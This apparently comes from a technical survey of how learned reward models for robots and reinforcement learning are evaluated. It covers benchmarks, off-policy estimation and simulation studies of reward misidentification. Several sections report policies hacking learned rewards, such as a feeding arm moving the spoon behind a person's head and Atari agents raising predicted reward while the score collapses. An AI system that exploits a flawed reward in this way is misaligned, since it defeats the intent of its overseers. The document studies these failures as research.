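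Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the person. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of these pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so it ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between score and label, and lower is better. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure. It needs a yes-or-no label, so here A and B count as success and the rest as failure. Time-order correlation, which robotics papers call value-order correlation, is the correlation between the score of each frame in one successful recording and the frame's position in time.

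| Model | Final scores, A to E | Scores of five frames in A | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall | MAE | ROC-AUC | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 2, 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Q | 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| R | 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Clock | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

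R has the lowest error, although it scores a spoon dropped on the table higher than one on the rim. P orders everything correctly but has more than twice R's error, because its scores are the labels compressed into a narrower range. If the robot receives one undiscounted reward at the end of each attempt, the same policies are best under P and under the labels, so P's error doesn't harm training. The error does matter if the robot stops whenever the score reaches 4, because P's scores never get that high. ROC-AUC can't detect this problem because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

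The last model looks only at the clock. It gives every attempt full marks at the end and has a perfect time-order correlation.

### RoboRewardBench and its manufactured failures

*RoboReward* includes a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, with 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robot. A model sees the instruction and the video and grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) through 3 (good progress, but major requirements unmet) to 5 (every requirement met). The developers chose five levels after finding in simulation that policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success label. A continuous score worked about as well, but people label five levels more consistently.

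Most of the recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. The demonstrations are successes, so the developers created failures in two ways. Counterfactual relabelling pairs a video with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. Clipping cuts the video short so that the robot seems to stop partway through the original instruction. A chain of language models generates the new instructions and filters out doubtful examples. For the test set, people also checked every example and discarded those whose label they could not confirm. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many borderline cases.

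The remaining 1,000 of the 2,831 recordings come from RoboArena, where people run robot policies in real scenes and grade the results. These recordings include failures that policies made on their own.

The first evaluation covered 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input. RoboReward 8B, which the developers had trained on similar data, had the lowest average error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini had 0.691, the larger GPT-5 had 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, had 0.906. The worst model had 1.607, while always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five labels were equally common. Errors varied widely between the component datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, and RoboReward 8B's reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot.

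The headline figure averages over component datasets rather than recordings. RoboArena supplies 35% of the recordings, but the published averages imply that it has less than 5% of the weight. The figure therefore mostly measures how well a model grades successes and manufactured failures.

Removing all the manufactured failures from the training set of the smaller RoboReward 4B raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. *RoboReward* interprets this as evidence that a general reward model needs many kinds of failure, because RoboArena covers only one robot platform. That may be right, but training on manufactured failures may mainly help with manufactured failures, since outside RoboArena the same procedure produced the failures in both the training set and the test set.

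*Robo2Process* (2026) found a similar split. The paper tests how well models understand the course of a manipulation. Across 11 open models, those that understood it better tended to have lower error on RoboRewardBench (rank correlation 0.82). Extra training on such material reduced the overall error of both RoboReward-sized models. On RoboArena, however, the smaller model's error fell from 1.089 to 1.046, while the larger model's rose from 0.996 to 1.018.

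### Robometer's test sets

Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, holds over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with human videos and simulations. The failed attempts come from policies running unattended, existing collections of robot errors, and simulated demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Training compares good attempts with bad ones. It also pairs recordings of different tasks under one instruction, and assigns zero progress to a recording of the wrong task even if the robot did that task correctly. Robometer reduces every video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

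Liang and colleagues wanted a test that no existing reward model could have trained on, so they recorded 976 new attempts at three universities. The set covers six embodiments, including human hands, and three do not appear in RBM-1M. For each task they collected attempts of different quality and labelled them failed, suboptimal or successful. One part has 30 successes and 45 failures at putting bread in an oven. They measured time-order correlation on the successful attempts and Kendall's correlation on the ordering of attempts by quality.

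Robometer scored 0.94 on time order and 0.64 on ranking, against 0.88 and 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. Trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, Robometer scored 0.55 on ranking, so most of its ranking lead came from its larger dataset.

Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the training, are more informative about the measures themselves:

| Training of Robometer | Time order | Ranking (Kendall) |
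|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding failure data doubled the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones but hardly changed time-order correlation, so the data would have seemed useless to someone who checked only that correlation. On a separate set of robot failures, an ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on that set scored higher than an unadapted Robometer on time order (0.73 against 0.65) but much lower on ranking (0.10 against 0.44).

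### Current scores

Leng, Man and colleagues at NVIDIA published newer results in *FLORA* (October 2026). They tested their own labelling model, Flora, and a set of general-purpose models on both benchmarks. They also built a test from 40 recordings of two-armed robots, in which people had marked each half-second step as normal, suboptimal or a failure. The last column gives the share of failure steps that each model detected.

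| Model | RoboRewardBench MAE | Ranking, Robometer's set | Time order, Robometer's set | Failure steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.996 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 | 0.997 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.993 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.633 | 0.986 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.971 | 3.3% |
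| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.631 | 0.986 | 0.3% |

Flora's error is 40% below that of RoboReward 8B, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra comes from partly completed tasks. Time-order correlation no longer distinguishes the models. Flora's correlation is high partly because Leng and colleagues compute its progress by adding up per-step rewards, which are mostly positive, so the total rises with time whatever the video contains.

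The last column shows a much larger weakness. GPT-6 Astra is the best of these models at ranking whole attempts, yet it identified none of the moments at which an attempt failed. Flora identified about half, but it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. Its training included in-house labels of the same kind, which gave it an advantage. A model that gives a reward at every step needs this ability, and a high score for grading finished attempts is weak evidence of it.

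### Comparison with human evaluators

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots are too optimistic because they are trained on too little bad behaviour. They tested three models on recordings from RoboArena, where human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWiND is a network trained on demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress in each frame. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. For each attempt, they added up a model's per-frame rewards, then checked how often the totals ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluators did.

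The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and was between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing gives 50%.

Two of their videos illustrate the problem. In one, a robot must lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models' rewards keep rising. In the other, a robot pours nuts towards a plate and some land on the table, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In both cases the robot moves much as it would in a successful attempt.

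Some of the disagreement may come from summing the per-frame outputs. If a model's output is a progress score between 0 and 1, a success that climbs steadily to 1 over 40 frames totals about 20, and a failure that stays at 0.5 for 80 frames totals 40. The failure gets the higher total even though the model correctly scored it as half finished. This could make the percentages too low, but it wouldn't explain why rewards rise through a collision.

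Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. For the hardest tasks, the model also needed per-frame rewards for a failed attempt, which raised accuracy by about 10%. No person had written such rewards, so the team sampled ten sets from GVL and kept those that ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the evaluators had. The examples came from the same tasks as the test recordings, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks for which no one has recorded failures.

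They also consider three objections. The first is that vision-language models have already seen many accidents on the internet. They reply that this footage rarely shows robots and does not include people's judgements of how bad each mistake was. The second is that the models lack necessary information because cameras miss forces and touch. This is a weak explanation for the errors in the study, because the human evaluators could judge the same behaviour without feeling those forces either. The third is that models could report their uncertainty, so that nobody would need to collect more failures. But measuring how often a model wrongly approves of bad behaviour still requires examples of that behaviour.

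### What the recordings leave out

A clipped video shows competent movement that stops early, and a relabelled one shows competent movement towards a different goal. Neither contains a slipping grip, a spill or a collision, and reversing a video doesn't add them. A reward model can therefore do well on manufactured failures by identifying which object moved where, without detecting clumsy or harmful behaviour.

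*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots. People labelled the conditions that held at each moment and whether the camera showed enough to judge the task. Four groups of tests separate success from the things that usually accompany it: the robot makes the right motion without any effect, it puts the object in the wrong place, it achieves the goal and then undoes it, or the camera angle needed to judge success is missing.

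Of the 27 reward models and other evaluators run on these tests, the best ranked finished attempts well enough to select or filter recordings. However, their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the recording had advanced more closely than the state of the task, and none of them indicated when the decisive view was missing. The RoboReward model was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress, which is consistent with its training on final states.

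Even natural failures come from policies that were not optimized to raise the score of the reward model under test, so tricks such as holding the spoon up to the camera are unlikely to appear in any of these test sets.

### Estimating a policy's return from logs

Labelled benchmarks test judgements of existing behaviour. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using only records of what other policies did. If the records include people's ratings, it can predict how people would rate a policy trained on a learned reward before that policy acts. The ratings must come from people, because an estimate based on ratings from the learned reward would contain all of the learned reward's errors.

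Importance sampling is the basic method. Call the policy that produced the log β and the new policy π. Each logged attempt *i* has a return *g*ᵢ, and the method weights it by how much more likely π was than β to take the same actions:

$$\hat G(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is right on average if β sometimes takes every action that π might take. But each weight is a product of one ratio per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step the arm can advance or wait, that β does each half the time, and that π advances with probability 0.8. Each advance multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each wait multiplies it by 0.4. If every attempt earns a return of 1, the correct answer is 1 and the estimate is the average weight. The variance of a weight after *H* steps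 is 1.36^*H* − 1.

| Steps | Variance of one weight | Attempts needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 365 |
| 10 | 20.6 | about 2,100 |
| 50 | about 4.8 million | about 475 million |

An arm that makes ten decisions a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. At 50 steps, an attempt with 25 advances and 25 waits has a weight of about 0.000014. The result depends almost entirely on a few rare attempts, because nearly all the logged ones have weights close to zero.

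Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end.

Model-based estimates replace importance weights with a model fitted to the log. The model predicts either returns or how the environment responds, and researchers use it to calculate what the policy π would earn. These estimates vary much less than weighted ones, but errors in the model make them wrong, and the model is least reliable for actions that are rare in the log.

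A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it. For a single decision it is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat V_{\mathrm{model}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,(g_i-\hat g_i),$$

where ĝᵢ is the model's prediction for logged attempt *i*. Suppose the arm can grip the spoon by its handle, which succeeds 90% of the time, or by its bowl, which succeeds 50% of the time. The logged policy uses each grip equally often and the new one uses the handle 80% of the time, so its true success rate is 0.82. A crude model predicts 0.7 for both grips and therefore estimates 0.7. The average correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, which brings the estimate to 0.82. Plain importance sampling also gives 0.82 on average, but with a variance of 0.52 per logged attempt, against 0.18 for the doubly robust version. Even a poor model helps, because the weights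 now multiply the model's errors instead of the full returns. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are correct. Over a long task it still contains products of weights, so the variance can still explode.

### Two versions for human feedback

Human ratings often arrive only at the end of an attempt, which is the worst case for these methods. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, try to spread each rating over the steps that led to it. A network assigns a human reward to every step, and the discounted rewards must add up to the person's final rating. Many assignments meet this condition, so a second rule favours similar rewards for similar situations, with similarity determined by a separate network trained on the logs. Any standard method can then use the reconstructed rewards. Gao, Gao and colleagues prove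 that true per-step human rewards would reduce the variance of importance sampling under certain assumptions, but the reconstructed rewards are only estimates of the true ones.

In one experiment, four people with Parkinson's disease received deep brain stimulation from an implanted device, and different policies adjusted the stimulation's strength every two seconds. Half of the human return was the patient's satisfaction rating, and half came from measured hand speed and tremor. Each session had at least 300 steps. The researchers tested six policies per patient for more than 100 minutes each to obtain their true values. Reconstruction gave smaller errors and better rankings than placing the whole rating on the last step, with all four estimation methods they tried.

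The engineers' own reward, which penalised an abnormal brain signal and high stimulation, agreed poorly with the human return, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute the minus signs to the reward consisting of penalties, but subtracting a constant to make every value negative does not change a correlation. Unless they correlated the sizes of the penalties, policies that did better on the engineers' reward tended to have lower human returns. Six policies per patient are too few to be sure of this.

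The other experiment used a tutoring program in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the program let the student work alone, offered hints or displayed the solution. The human return was the improvement between two exams. The experiment used logs from 1,148 students over four years to predict the results of four policies that 140 students used in the fifth year.

| Estimation method | Error: rating on last step | Error: reconstructed | Rank correlation: last step | Rank correlation: reconstructed | Regret: last step | Regret: reconstructed |
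|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Visit-frequency correction | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Learned value function | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Regret here is the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best of the four. It barely changed, and it rose slightly for importance sampling. Better estimates did not lead to a better choice of policy, which is usually the purpose of estimating. A rank correlation among four policies is also based on only six pairs.

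In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) estimate how often a language model's first choice of answer would be a person's favourite, using data logged from another model. In that data, the other model produces a ranked list of answers and a person puts them in order of preference. Ordinary importance sampling weights each list by the probability of its exact order. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues assume that the person's favourite depends only on which answers are in the list, so they weight by the probability of the set instead. Seven answers, for example, have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set. If the list contains every possible answer, the weight is exactly 1 and the variance from weighting disappears.

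They tested this on 500 stored prompts with seven answers each. They used one small language model's probabilities as the log and gradually shifted the evaluated policy towards another model. With lists of more than two answers, the set-based method had the smallest error and ordinary importance sampling had the largest. In synthetic tests, the purely model-based estimate became worse than importance sampling as they made its reward model less accurate, while the doubly robust versions were less affected.

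This gain depends on treating a whole answer as one action, which avoids a long product of weights, and on having a fixed list of possible answers. Bhargava and colleagues could evaluate a different choice among the seven logged answers, but not a model that writes a new one. Robot policies have both problems because they take many steps and their movements rarely match the logged ones exactly.

### When any reward will do

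A third way to use logged data is to label it with the learned reward, train a policy on it offline, and run the policy in a simulator. Good performance is evidence for the learned reward only if the policy would have done worse with an uninformative one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this by replacing the true reward in D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks, with zero everywhere or with one constant.

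On 12 of 17 tasks, the policy lost less than a fifth of the performance that the true reward could account for. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, a policy trained with the true reward scored 1,152, one trained with a constant reward scored 1,193, and a random policy scored 18. Much of this is due to the learning algorithm, which copies the actions in the data when the reward is zero everywhere. This is enough to perform well if the data come from a competent policy.

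A learned reward can easily look good under these conditions. On the same hopping task, where a random policy scores 0% and the true reward 100%, a reward that Shin and colleagues learned from preferences reached 94%, while the constant reward reached 104%.

The reward matters when the data are random or come from many different tasks. In a maze where the recorded agent travelled between arbitrary points, a policy trained with the true reward scored 135, while one trained with a constant reward scored 31, below the 45 of a random policy. The learned reward reached 86% of the true reward's performance there, which is evidence in its favour. Other tasks required behaviour that the data never show from start to finish, such as circling an open maze when every recording is a trip from one point to another. Policies trained on rewards learned from people's preferences produced this behaviour,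 which copying the data could not have produced.

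## Simulation experiments with frozen and updated reward models

In a simulator, where the true reward is known, researchers can train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, using the same algorithm and number of training steps. The second policy shows what the algorithm achieves when the reward is correct.

Researchers can tell a faulty learned reward from a failure of training by comparing a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward, scoring each under both rewards. If the policy trained on the true reward gets the higher return under the learned reward, the training is at fault, because the algorithm missed behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward. If the policy that is worse under the true reward gets the higher return under the learned reward, the learned reward is at fault.

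Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used this check in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found an example of each fault in Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. When the reward was learned from 780 comparisons, the policy trained on it had a higher learned return than the policy trained on the true reward (1,608 against 1,101) but a lower true return (1,627 against 3,447), so the learned reward was wrong. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward had the lower learned return (191 against 816), so its poor true return of 1,237 came from the policy training. Someone who only watched the robot would have seen it run slowly both times, and might have collected more labels in the second case, when the remedy was to train the policy better.

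### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues ran their main experiments on Reacher, the two-jointed arm on which Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD, and on two care tasks. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They paired every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a reward network to these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts, froze it, and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

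In the last two columns, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first and the one trained on the true reward second.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned returns | True returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 | −42.7 and −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 | −27 and 129 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 | −47 and 248 |

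All three are cases of reward misidentification. Each reward gives its own bad policy a higher return than the good one, so poor training can't explain the result.

The data are less rich than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs come from 324 attempts by one expert with varying amounts of noise. Many are easy comparisons between a nearly clean attempt and a nearly random one. Using more pairs helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Success rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher, and the extra pairs made almost no difference in Itch Scratching.

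To see the error in Feeding, let *x* be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The distance part of the true reward is −|*x*|. Nearly all the recorded attempts stay in front of the face, where −|*x*| equals *x*, so a reward of *x* fits them equally well. But 10 cm behind the mouth, the true distance reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

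In Reacher, the learned reward correctly ranked reaching the target above merely folding up the arm, but it gave the highest return to an arm that folds up and then spins very fast. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly affected the ranking of the recorded attempts, but a policy can move the joints far faster than in any recording, and then even a small weight on speed dominates the reward. The policy for Itch Scratching similarly turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

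### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with distractors, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, these include the joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and the more distractors remained, the worse it became. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which any correct reward needs.

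A small amount of label noise greatly reduced policy performance, even though test accuracy stayed high. The noise came from a simulated labeller that chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula and got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others that had 98.5% and were trained on less data. Adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed the same. The EPIC distance also failed to predict policy performance when computed on the recordings, where a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). The order was reversed on situations the policies reached in training.

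The results on hidden variables matter for robots that judge their work through a camera. In Feeding, the researchers removed the inputs that record where the food goes. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% in these runs with all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without seeing the food variables, so a robot can do this task without information that a reward model needs to judge it.

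Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more data, larger networks, perfect labels, no distractors and every relevant input. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network did not learn this combination from examples. Adding an input that indicates whether a scratch has just happened improved performance greatly, but that input already contains most of what the network was supposed to learn.

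The trouble starts when a policy leaves the recorded situations, so Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving them. They trained a classifier to distinguish recorded situations from new ones, and subtracted its estimate of the shift from the learned reward. The policies got worse because the classifier was frozen too, and they learned to exploit it along with the reward.

### Later tests of reward confusion

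Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) describe a benchmark of six small grid tasks with deliberately misleading clues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Where recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, although the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not in the test.

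A standard reward model, learned offline and then used to train a policy, gave very uneven returns. On a task with lava to avoid, the mean return over five runs was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the goal and others the clue. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by choosing which recordings to ask about. Their method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty and inserts it into a single ordered list, so each placement implies many comparisons. On the lava task, this raised the mean to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The gains on other tasks were smaller, the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong", and every method did badly on a task about finding the right door. Although the method chooses its questions as it goes, it asks only about existing recordings, so it cannot distinguish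 the goal from a clue that holds in all of them.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) did the same for robot arms in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. The arm must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour. For pulling, a reward model trained on camera images with comparisons alone ranked 100% of ordinary held-out pairs correctly, but only 5% after the researchers swapped the colours. Accuracy this far below 50% means its rankings followed colour almost all the time.

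Their remedy is to attach a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and to make the predicted preference depend on the part of the network's representation that matches the reason. After training on all four tasks together, accuracy after the colour swap was between 96% and 100%. The reasons account for only part of this gain, as training on all four tasks without them already brought accuracy to between 53% and 87%. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. A program supplied the reasons, which were always correct.

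The colour swap is an offline test that catches the error before anyone trains a policy, but someone has to suspect colour first to think of running it. The equivalent in the Feeding task would have been to include attempts that overshoot the mouth, which is easy to think of only after seeing a policy overshoot.

Reward models with different offline scores can also produce policies that perform similarly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but policies trained offline with them on 12 D4RL tasks performed about equally well. This may reflect the benchmark more than the reward models, because Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward does nearly as well as the true one on many D4RL tasks.

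### Labels gathered at the start or throughout training

Every reward model described so far stayed frozen while the policy trained on it. Two older experiments, both on Atari games, examined what happens when the reward model keeps receiving new labels during policy training.

Christiano and colleagues ran their method with comparisons collected throughout training, as usual, and again with all the comparisons collected at the start. A program that knew the game score supplied 5,500 labels per game. The version with all comparisons collected at the start did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies repeating the same sequence of shots. According to the researchers, the policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward.

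The early clips come from an untrained player. Such a player loses most points in Pong, so these clips probably show it missing the ball often and scoring rarely. The experiment therefore changed both the timing of the labels and the quality of the play they covered.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) came closer to separating the two in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert's demonstrations in nine games. The reward model then learned from 500 initial comparisons and 6,300 more spread over 50 million steps of play. For the frozen condition, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch on the finished reward model from the most successful run. From its first step, the new agent therefore had a reward based on all 6,800 labels, including those on skilled play.

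Agents trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept being updated, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed, which is reward hacking. This happened partly because the learned reward was mistimed. It usually matched the score well over intervals of 1,000 steps but less well over intervals of 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late.

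The labels corrected the first agent's mistakes, but the second agent made different ones. Gleave and colleagues saw the same pattern in PointMaze, where learned rewards that worked for the policies trained alongside them failed for new policies. The Atari evidence is more limited than its reputation suggests. The published curves in which learned reward rises while game score falls show one run for each of the three games, and the researchers report no comparable collapse in the other six.

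### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually treat offline and online feedback as complementary. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* starts with stored comparisons and adds new ones within a fixed budget. The stored data consistently reduced the regret of the policy chosen at the end, but finding the best policy still required online training.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested online feedback on four tasks where reward hacking is most likely: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. Each task has a plausible hand-written reward that leads to bad behaviour. For example, a reward for average speed makes the self-driving cars block the slip road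 so that no other cars can join.

The experiments included the standard online method, which learns a reward from scratch and collects new comparisons after each round of training. It could do well with enough labels, but its performance was unstable, and more labels sometimes made it worse, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. In a simulator, researchers can use the true reward to see which round produced the best policy, but without it they wouldn't know when to stop.

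Their own method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects comparisons between its attempts and those of a fixed reference policy. The training discourages any correction when the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the training favors lowering the reward of the worse attempt, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. The method was more stable in three of the four tasks, and by the end of the label budget it matched or beat every alternative in all four.

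The researchers also trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards without collecting more labels. Performance stayed stable or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually declined in the insulin task. In that task, the labels had made the reward safe only for the amount of optimisation that took place while the researchers were collecting them.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, which learns from ratings instead of comparisons. R4 takes one attempt from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If a person rates three attempts at the spoon task 0, 1 and 2, and the model swaps the first two, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Training uses smoothed ranks so that small changes in the network change the penalty. An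 earlier method, RbRL, pushes all attempts with the same rating towards the same return, which discards differences between them.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with both kinds of feedback, using ratings that a program derived from the true reward. With offline feedback, policies trained on R4's rewards learned faster or ended with higher returns than RbRL's on all three tasks. With online feedback, R4 learned faster than RbRL and three preference methods on three of six tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. The offline and online experiments used different tasks and comparison methods, so they can't show which kind of feedback is better. Unlike the early clips in Pong, the offline data covered good attempts as well as bad, because they came from an agent trained on the true reward and included equal numbers of attempts from every rating class.

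Eight people also rated recordings, with 100 ratings per task. They used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true returns. R4 still did better than RbRL, and only slightly worse than it did with simulated ratings. But the participants rated a fixed set of recordings, so the study doesn't test how people rate a policy that is learning from them.

### Whether live feedback cures reward hacking

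Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and suggest that continued human feedback effectively prevents it in Atari. A plausible mechanism is that when the agent finds a loophole, the labeller sees clips of it and marks them as bad, and the updated reward model stops rewarding it.

This process can work only after the agent has begun to use the loophole. Even with live feedback, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Under the published schedule, each round of 100,000 steps supplied about 53 pairs of clips near the start of training and about 5 near the end. By a rough calculation, if a loophole appears in 1% of clips, the labeller has about a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in a round early in training and about a 10% chance late in training. For the late chance to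 reach 65%, the loophole has to appear in about 10% of clips. A temporary drop in score does no harm in a game, but a robot may break something before the reward is corrected.

A program produced most of the Atari labels. When people provided the labels instead, also throughout training, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Judged by the game score, these agents were exploiting a faulty reward that continued feedback had not fixed, although they were arguably doing what the annotator's labels rewarded. Each of these reward models could be examined in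 only one run with human labels.

Tien and colleagues also tried live feedback. After the usual offline training, they took 10 attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policies were still poor. True return and success rate alone don't rule out that the policy needed more training, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fresh labels are enough.

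The evidence suggests only that live feedback can remove a loophole when it appears often enough in the clips and the labeller recognises it. The reward model must also be able to learn the correction, which it failed to do in Itch Scratching. The reward is frozen again once labelling stops.

### Labellers that answer by the true reward

Simulated labellers make these experiments affordable, but the simplest kind always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic, and in *B-Pref* they provide labellers with various human weaknesses. All are based on the Bradley-Terry formula, with β and γ added:

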